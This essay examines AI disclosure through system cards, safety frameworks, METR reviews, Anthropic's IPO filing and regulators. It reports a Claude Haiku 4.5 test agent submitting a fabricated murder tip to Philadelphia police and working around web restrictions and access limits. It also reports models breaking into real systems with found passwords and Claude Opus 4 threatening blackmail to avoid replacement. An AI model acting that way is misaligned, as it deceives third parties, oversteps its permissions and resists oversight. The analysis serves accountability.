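An engineer who asked Fable 5 for help with training code that afternoon and got a poor answer might have spent the rest of the day looking for a mistake in their own work. They could have learned from the system card that Anthropic was deliberately limiting some answers, but not whether theirs was one of them.

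Two days later, Anthropic changed the limit. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated June 11, records a new description of the safeguard and a change in how it behaves. Requests that trigger it now go to one of the company's Opus models instead. Anthropic added that the limit no longer differed in kind from Fable's other safeguards, which suggests that users could now see it too.

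The timing doesn't prove that criticism caused the change. Anthropic may have had other reasons, and two days is very little time to hear complaints, redesign a safeguard and rewrite the card. But outsiders could object to the hidden limit only because Anthropic had published it. Someone who ran into it would have seen only a mediocre answer, which could have had many other causes. A notice couldn't have exposed the problem either, since the problem was Anthropic's decision not to give one.

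In this case the public document seems to have helped bring about a situated disclosure, which was still necessary. The engineer needs to see the switch when it happens so they can ask a different question or use another tool. Users also need to see when Fable 5's other safeguards trigger. At launch, Anthropic reported that these triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. A biologist who sees that a safeguard has caught a harmless question can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for life sciences.

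An older finding may have had a greater effect on training, but publication had less to do with that effect. In tests described in Anthropic's May 2025 card, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and newspapers around the world reported it. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as later saying that after the Claude 4 models it clearly needed to improve its safety training. According to Anthropic, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its test for this kind of behaviour. However, the company knew about the finding before anyone else and might well have retrained its models even if it had never published the card.

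Full marks on that test didn't mean that Haiku 4.5 would behave well everywhere.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about homicides. At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a form that began "I may have information regarding this case". It claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) notes.

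Anthropic's instructions to the model had a gap because they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to the ABC News story in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 had come out nine months earlier. It covers the model's safety when working autonomously, its alignment, and its tendency to find shortcuts in tests. The police could not have learned from it about a tip that the model hadn't yet sent. They also had no reason to read it, because they weren't using Claude; they ran a public website that someone else's test reached.

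The police didn't notice the tip because their system marked it as spam and never passed it to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the form | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
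| October 8 | The two sides meet | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a general report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, closer to three months, and Anthropic itself didn't know about the tip for the first 72. A rule requiring immediate notice on discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days. To avoid the rest, Anthropic would have had to monitor what its models were doing on other people's websites and catch the submission when it happened. A duty to notify achieves little if the organisation isn't looking for incidents, and a badly written one might reward it for not looking.

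The nine-day delay may also have been too long. Anthropic knew by September 28 that the police had false information about a murder in their records, and it could not be sure that nobody was acting on it. The delay was harmless because of the spam filter, not because of anything Anthropic did.

#### A report to the world and a message to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is the general report. Anthropic presents it as part of an effort to publish findings more often than its system cards and regular risk reports allow. It sorts the behaviour into four categories:

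- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

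Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the police appear by name only in a closing note, because they had issued their own press release that day.

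A public account of a weakness in a named website helps anyone who wants to attack it. This is a decent reason for leaving details out of the report, and it is also why the report couldn't have replaced the message to the police. A private message to the people who run the site doesn't carry that risk, so Anthropic could tell them which page the model had visited and when.

Philadelphia's police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's published report quoted the tip with the street name removed. If Anthropic had published the report without contacting anyone, any of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States could have searched its records for those words, but only after someone there had read an AI company's research page and wondered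 whether the
incident involved their agency.

The message couldn't replace the report either, because one false tip looks like an isolated mistake to the police force that receives it. The report described the tip alongside incidents at other organisations, and Anthropic attributed most of them to the model's habit of working around obstacles instead of stopping. Other developers can check their models for this habit, and people who run public websites can prepare for it.

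However, the report is fairly weak even for those readers. As Rijo notes, Anthropic didn't state how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. The four categories could cover five incidents or five hundred. Without a count, nobody outside the company can judge whether the problem is rare, or compare this report with the next to see whether the problem is shrinking. Anthropic also investigated itself, and no outsider verified its account.

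The company shut down the process that had sent the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It had found the tip and told the police before it published anything, so publicity can't explain all of these changes, though the prospect of having to publish may have encouraged some of them.

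The victim's family, like the police, had an interest in knowing that somebody had sent false information about the case. Anyone who lived near the street and matched the description would have had the same interest if investigators had taken the tip seriously. The police could have identified these people more easily than Anthropic could. But the police haven't disclosed which murder the tip was about, so families with an unsolved case on the website can't tell from the public accounts whether the tip was about theirs.

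## Published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it will look for in future models and what it will do if it finds them, whereas a system card covers a model the developer has already built and tested. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a dozen companies committed to having one.

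### From risk to decision

Most frameworks have a similar structure. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) breaks it into four parts. The developer identifies ways its models could cause a catastrophe and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models for the relevant abilities. It specifies the safeguards a model needs after reaching a threshold. Finally, it decides who makes sure it follows these steps.

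One risk, for example, is that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The threshold might be "meaningful uplift", meaning significantly more help than the amateur could get elsewhere. If a model reaches it, the developer might have to protect the model against theft and add filters that block dangerous answers. Executives then decide whether these safeguards are good enough to release the model. If the safeguards aren't, the developer is supposed to wait.

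The threshold is often the weak point of a safety framework. Suppose amateurs complete 20% of the steps in a test without the model and 35% with it. If the developer hasn't defined a "meaningful" improvement in advance, it can decide after seeing the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of twelve companies had few or no numerical thresholds.

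OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself would be met if, for several months, a new generation of model took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of 20). OpenAI committed to halting further development at its highest thresholds, but its leadership kept the final say on all decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

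### What three sets of rules require

Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to write them. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026 |
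| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Its framework | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risks |
| What goes only to the authorities | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | Incident reports | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
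| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU deadline is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why.

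SB 53 also allows the state to fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The EU can fine a general-purpose AI developer 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be at least $15 million for the same company. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause than a promise to pause, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

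Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers transparency laws like these the right place to start, because they can provide evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this approach is too slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei expects. The objection is stronger if the evidence companies publish is also incomplete.

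### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results.

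Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by copying what others had already done.

These scores rate only what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues didn't check what the companies did, but they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. A company with careful staff and a short framework would score badly. But since the public sees only the framework, the scores are a reasonable guide to what an outsider can hold a company to.

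The companies did relatively well on transparency, although the lowest score was zero. Anthropic scored 77% for its commitments to share test results, more than double its overall score, while OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments in some cases but didn't commit to publishing its results.

On other kinds of openness the gaps were just as wide:

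- xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% for committing to tell the public about risks, against 25% for Google DeepMind.
- Microsoft scored 90% for explaining who makes decisions. Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic scored 10%.
- Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for specifying what they would share with governments and other companies. OpenAI scored 10%.
- All twelve scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

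A commitment to publish test results is less useful if readers don't know what result would be unacceptable. They might learn that a model did well on a test of hacking skills but have no way to tell whether the developer should have withheld it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear reason. SB 53 should help, because it requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. The explanation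 made the decision easier to debate, but outsiders could no longer rely on the commitment.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A framework sets out what a company will do if it reaches a threshold, so readers also need to know whether it has. Anthropic covers this in a risk report every three to six months. The 186-page August 2026 edition disclosed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026).

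One risk it covers is that AI might speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its own work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks checking how fast the company was moving. It received internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

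| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this estimate little weight, because someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

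#### A public report and a private one

Anthropic had also given METR a private version of the August report, in which it expressed less certainty than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

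A year of progress takes about 185 days at 1.97 times the old pace and about 183 days at twice the old pace. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would have assumed a much bigger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a stronger reading from METR's Ajeya Cotra, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10 that it had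 met a threshold for AI-driven progress, based on what it expected of future models.

METR (2026) had already raised similar concerns in a May review of the February report. It found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

A journalist with only the public report couldn't have found the discrepancy, because the uncertainty was in the private version. Intermediaries can explain what a company publishes, but in this case only an intermediary with access to unpublished material could correct it.

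#### What METR could not publish

METR controlled the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact non-public information. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was trying to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

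This is a serious reason, since publishing how to speed up AI research could worsen the risk METR was investigating. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers where redactions mattered to its findings, which is much better than leaving them to assume they had seen everything. However, readers still have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged.

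METR's October review of another part of the August report had the opposite problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and had much less evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it, though the company also had less to hide because the reviewers had less evidence.

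A regulator could avoid some of this trade-off by seeing the evidence without publishing it. California receives summaries of the risks posed by models that companies use internally, and it can keep those summaries confidential. But the summaries come from the developers, so unless somebody checks the data behind them, the state may be no better informed than a reader of the August report.

### Whether notice could help in a catastrophe

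Nobody could have sent a useful personal notice about Anthropic's research speed, because it doesn't affect any one person in particular. This suggests a broader argument that aggregate disclosure, through public documents, is the only kind worth having. Someone wrongly refused a loan can appeal and get it a month later, but an appeal can't help someone dying from an engineered virus, and everyone else may be at risk too. Information about catastrophic risks is useful only if it reaches people who can prevent the disaster, such as regulators and company boards, before it happens.

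Stelling and colleagues provide some support for the premise. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but an AI catastrophe might be irreversible or global and leave no chance to learn. Even a well-written notice at the moment of impact would fail the tests of timing and power to act.

I think this is right about deciding whether to build or release a model, and no notice to individuals could replace a framework there.

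## Disclosures to investors

Investors, like company boards and regulators, can influence an AI developer before something goes wrong. Developers need enormous sums to build data centres, and investors can refuse to provide the money. US securities law requires a company to describe its business and its risks before it sells shares to the public, and anyone can read these documents for free.

Congress passed the first federal law requiring disclosures to investors in 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929, because people selling shares know far more about a business than the people buying them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the disclosures but doesn't vouch for them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Buyers have to judge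 for themselves, and they can sue if the company misled them.

A company going public files a registration statement on Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus for investors. The prospectus describes the company as a whole, but investors get it while they are still deciding whether to buy, so for them it works a bit like the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. The company's customers and anyone its products might hurt can also read the prospectus, but it is written for investors.

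### What a company has to tell investors

Whether a company must disclose a fact to investors depends mainly on whether the fact is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, TSC Industries v. Northway, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court later told judges to consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, which is a quarter of the value of a $2 billion company but only 0.03% of the value of a $1.5 trillion one.

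Injuries to customers can be material. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had heard from doctors that about a dozen patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2011. But Zicam brought in about 70% of the company's sales, so the reports threatened the whole business. The same number of injuries from a minor product at a much larger company might not have been material.

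The prospectus must also contain a risk factors section, which describes what could make the investment go badly. SEC rules discourage listing risks so general that they would apply to any company. But the sections tend to grow, because leaving out a warning can be expensive and adding one costs almost nothing.

Mistakes in a prospectus are expensive because people who buy shares in the offering don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can generally claim the fall in the share price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling shares at $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Settlements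 are usually much smaller than the theoretical maximum, but even 1% of it would far exceed California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework, which is $1 million.

A company can also mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, although it had recently found a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead, and Alphabet settled with the investors for $350 million and with the users for $7.5 million.

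### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on June 1, 2026. *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company can keep the draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published its filing on October 26 and set the share price 23 days later.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more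 passwords, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A catastrophe caused by AI might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's court fight with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could hurt its reputation and put off customers whoever won.

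Mills calls the disclosures unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, because documents like these are usually not very candid.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a more basic criticism, that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. If a doctor gets worse at spotting tumours after years of relying on software, patients are harmed long before shareholders notice. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's openness about AI's dangers as a risk to the company, because its public statements "may be used against us in litigation".

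Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else. Chakravorti created a register of such harms, and so has some stake in the idea. The statement would fill a gap, but it would still be an aggregate disclosure.

#### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The filing's most important safety disclosure changed twice in 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of what investors received. One way for Anthropic to meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research is to observe or expect two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

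| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The disclosure had said something could happen, and the November 2 change admits that it did. The Alphabet case gives companies reason to make this kind of correction. There is no public evidence of whether the lawyers, the SEC or METR's investigation prompted it, but a company facing billions of dollars in potential claims has a strong reason to correct the sentence before it sells any shares.

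The November 10 statement is the best evidence in favour of this kind of disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page for its safety framework. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's whole direction. But a member of the public who read only the safety documents would not have learned what the filing disclosed.

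Readers would still have learned little from the filing because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

#### Using the filing as a bystander

The person whose information the model accessed might want to know what it saw, whether anyone kept a copy and whether to change their passwords. They can't even tell from a sentence about "an individual" that it refers to them, so either Anthropic or the organisation that held the data would have to contact them. An investor doesn't need the name, because the sentence already shows that a model can break into real systems during Anthropic's tests, which might lead to lawsuits.

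The warning about safeguards is a little more useful to outsiders. A hospital choosing a chatbot could reasonably take it as a reason to add its own checks. But a user can't tell from the warning, or from the failure rates in a system card, whether a particular answer is wrong.

An ordinary reader can do very little about the research threshold except write to a politician. The filing serves regulators and legislators reasonably well because some readers compare successive versions of this long legal document.

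Anthropic's copyright settlement shows how much more an affected person needs to know than an investor does. In 2025 the company agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated books. The total, which is 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth when it went public, is enough for an investor, but an author has to know whether the settlement covers their book. The settlement therefore came with a searchable list of titles and notices to people who might have a claim.

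### AI warnings in annual reports

Listed companies update their risk factors every year in an annual report, the 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Many of the warnings were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

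The share is higher among the biggest companies. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025), by the business research group The Conference Board, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks, up from 12% in 2023. They cited damage to the company's reputation most often. That is a natural way to describe a faulty chatbot to shareholders, but it leaves out how a faulty answer affects the customer who receives it.

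It's hard to say how much of this growth reflects real changes in risk. Far more companies used AI in 2024 than in 2020. But once competitors have added a paragraph about AI, a cautious lawyer will probably add one too, whether or not the company has learned anything new. If a bank, a supermarket and an airline all write that AI "may produce inaccurate outputs", an investor can't tell which of them has a problem, and a customer is even less likely to.

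### Penalties for false claims

The threat of punishment should make investor documents more reliable than voluntary reports. The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI, a practice it calls "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said for years that it fed its clients' data into AI that helped choose investments, when it had no such capability. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

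In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice assistant to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for staff to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto was in financial trouble.

These are small penalties, and private lawsuits are usually the bigger threat for a large company. All of the cases concern companies that made their AI sound better than it was. Investors lose money when they pay for technology that doesn't exist, so one would expect the SEC to pursue such cases. A company that understated the harm to its users could be liable under the same law, but only if the harm mattered to investors, and any compensation would go to shareholders.

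### Whether investors can press managers

Supporters of investor disclosure can reply that if shareholders make managers behave better, the people harmed don't need to read anything or win a lawsuit. Shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares. Lytton and Tucker describe fund lawyers who used the duty to disclose to restrain portfolio managers, which suggests that the duty can change behavior before a document is published.

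Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power of this kind. One share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. The arrangement could protect safety from investors who want faster profits, which is Anthropic's stated reason for it. But it makes safety depend on the founders and the trust rather than on shareholders who have read the risk factors.

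As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people may include an injured user, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares.

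The warnings did not scare investors off either. On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell shares for between $70 and $78. A day later it priced them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that they opened at $111.50. All this happened within ten days of the announcement about the research threshold.

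Buyers may have read that announcement as good news. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. A shareholder may see research at twice the normal speed as a reason to buy, even though a safety researcher would see it as a reason for more safeguards. Extinction is an even stranger risk to disclose to investors, because selling their shares wouldn't protect them from it.

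### Harms too small for the share price

Most harms to individuals would cost shareholders very little. Suppose a chatbot gives a family bad legal advice, they lose a $400,000 home, and Anthropic compensates them in full. At the offering price the company had about 18 billion shares, so the payment would cost roughly two thousandths of a cent a share. Anthropic would have to compensate about 450 such families for the cost to reach one cent a share.

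The SEC's rule on lawsuits is similar. A company generally doesn't have to disclose a claim for damages if that claim and similar ones total no more than 10% of the company's current assets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If all of that counts as current assets, the limit is about $13 billion, and 32,000 families could sue over their homes without reaching it. That many lawsuits would surely be material for other reasons, but a single family's lawsuit almost certainly wouldn't be.

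A company can comply fully with securities law without telling investors about a product problem that ruined someone's life. This isn't a flaw in the law, because investors would struggle to find the facts that matter to them if the prospectus included every complaint about a product.

Companies can't safely ignore every small incident, though. Ten injuries may reveal a fault that will injure ten thousand users, and Matrixx had to take a dozen reports seriously for that reason. A growing company also has more to lose from a scandal than from paying compensation. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, the harms most likely to go undisclosed are probably scattered ones with no common cause for a journalist to report.

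### Securities rules written for the public

Congress has sometimes required companies to disclose information for the public's benefit, whether or not it is material to investors. Two disclosure requirements in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 are good tests of whether this works.

One part of the act concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were mining or taxing to pay for weapons. Listed companies that need these minerals for their products must investigate where the minerals come from and report to the SEC. Congress hoped companies would avoid suppliers that funded the armed groups, and that the groups would run out of money.

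*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) compared areas of the eastern Congo with different numbers of mines, before and after the act. It estimated that the act increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% in areas with an average number of gold mines. Armed groups may have turned to gold because it is easier to smuggle than the other minerals, or to robbing villagers because they could no longer tax the mines. *Conflict Minerals* (US Government Accountability Office, 2024) found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines.

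The law's effect is hard to isolate because the region was a war zone and the Congolese government also suspended mining in parts of it in 2010. But even on the more favourable reading, the rule didn't achieve its aim. An electronics company's report was many steps removed from a Congolese village. Many buyers reportedly found it easier to leave the region than to work out which mines were clean, and their leaving hurt miners who had nothing to do with the fighting.

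The act's other rule required mining companies to include safety violations and deaths at their American mines in their financial reports. This information was already on a government website, so any change must have come from putting it in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports*, compared mines owned by companies that report to the SEC with mines owned by companies that don't. Miners benefited without having to read the reports. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%.

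The two rules differ mainly in how much control the company has over the harm, since a mine owner can repair a roof but a phone maker can't disarm a militia. AI developers are more like the mine owner with their own tests and safeguards, but more like the phone maker when a bank or an employer uses their model to make decisions. A rule that made developers report serious incidents in a standard form in their annual reports might therefore reduce some kinds of harm. The mining rule also relied on inspectors who visited the mines and counted violations the same way everywhere, and nobody does this for AI yet. Even with the mining rule, an injured miner still needed an accident report and a compensation claim.

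### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Consumer protection law offers another route that doesn't depend on share prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, so materiality depends on what matters to customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A small harm to many people can be substantial. If a chatbot company misled a million subscribers into wasting $20 each, the FTC could bring a case even though the $20 million loss would be about 0.001% of Anthropic's value at the offering.

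In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation it had started that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the investigation could be costly and force changes to how the company designs its models.

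The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Its investigators can demand internal records that no company would put in a prospectus, but they normally keep those records confidential, so the demands alone don't inform people harmed by a model. A settlement could require the company to tell them. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Flo Health, whose period-tracking app had shared users' health data after promising to keep it private, required the company to notify affected users.

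## Privacy notices and consent

The FTC could act against Flo Health because the company broke a written promise to its users. Most websites and apps make such promises in a privacy policy, a public document that describes what data a company collects, how it uses the data and who else receives it. Under notice and consent, the policy also helps make those uses permissible once the user ticks a box to agree.

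A privacy policy is an aggregate disclosure, since every user gets the same text, but each person consents individually when they hand over their data. Notice and consent therefore assumes that a public document has informed each person who agrees to it. Researchers have been testing that assumption for about two decades, so there is unusually good evidence on whether a public disclosure can replace individual notice.

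### How companies came to publish privacy policies

The notice-and-consent approach goes back to 1973, when a US government advisory committee proposed principles for computerised records. Under these principles, people should know that a record about them exists, be able to correct it, and be able to stop an organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the law professor Daniel Solove points out that nearly all later versions of the principles leave open which data a company may collect. A company may do almost anything with the data once people have been notified and have agreed.

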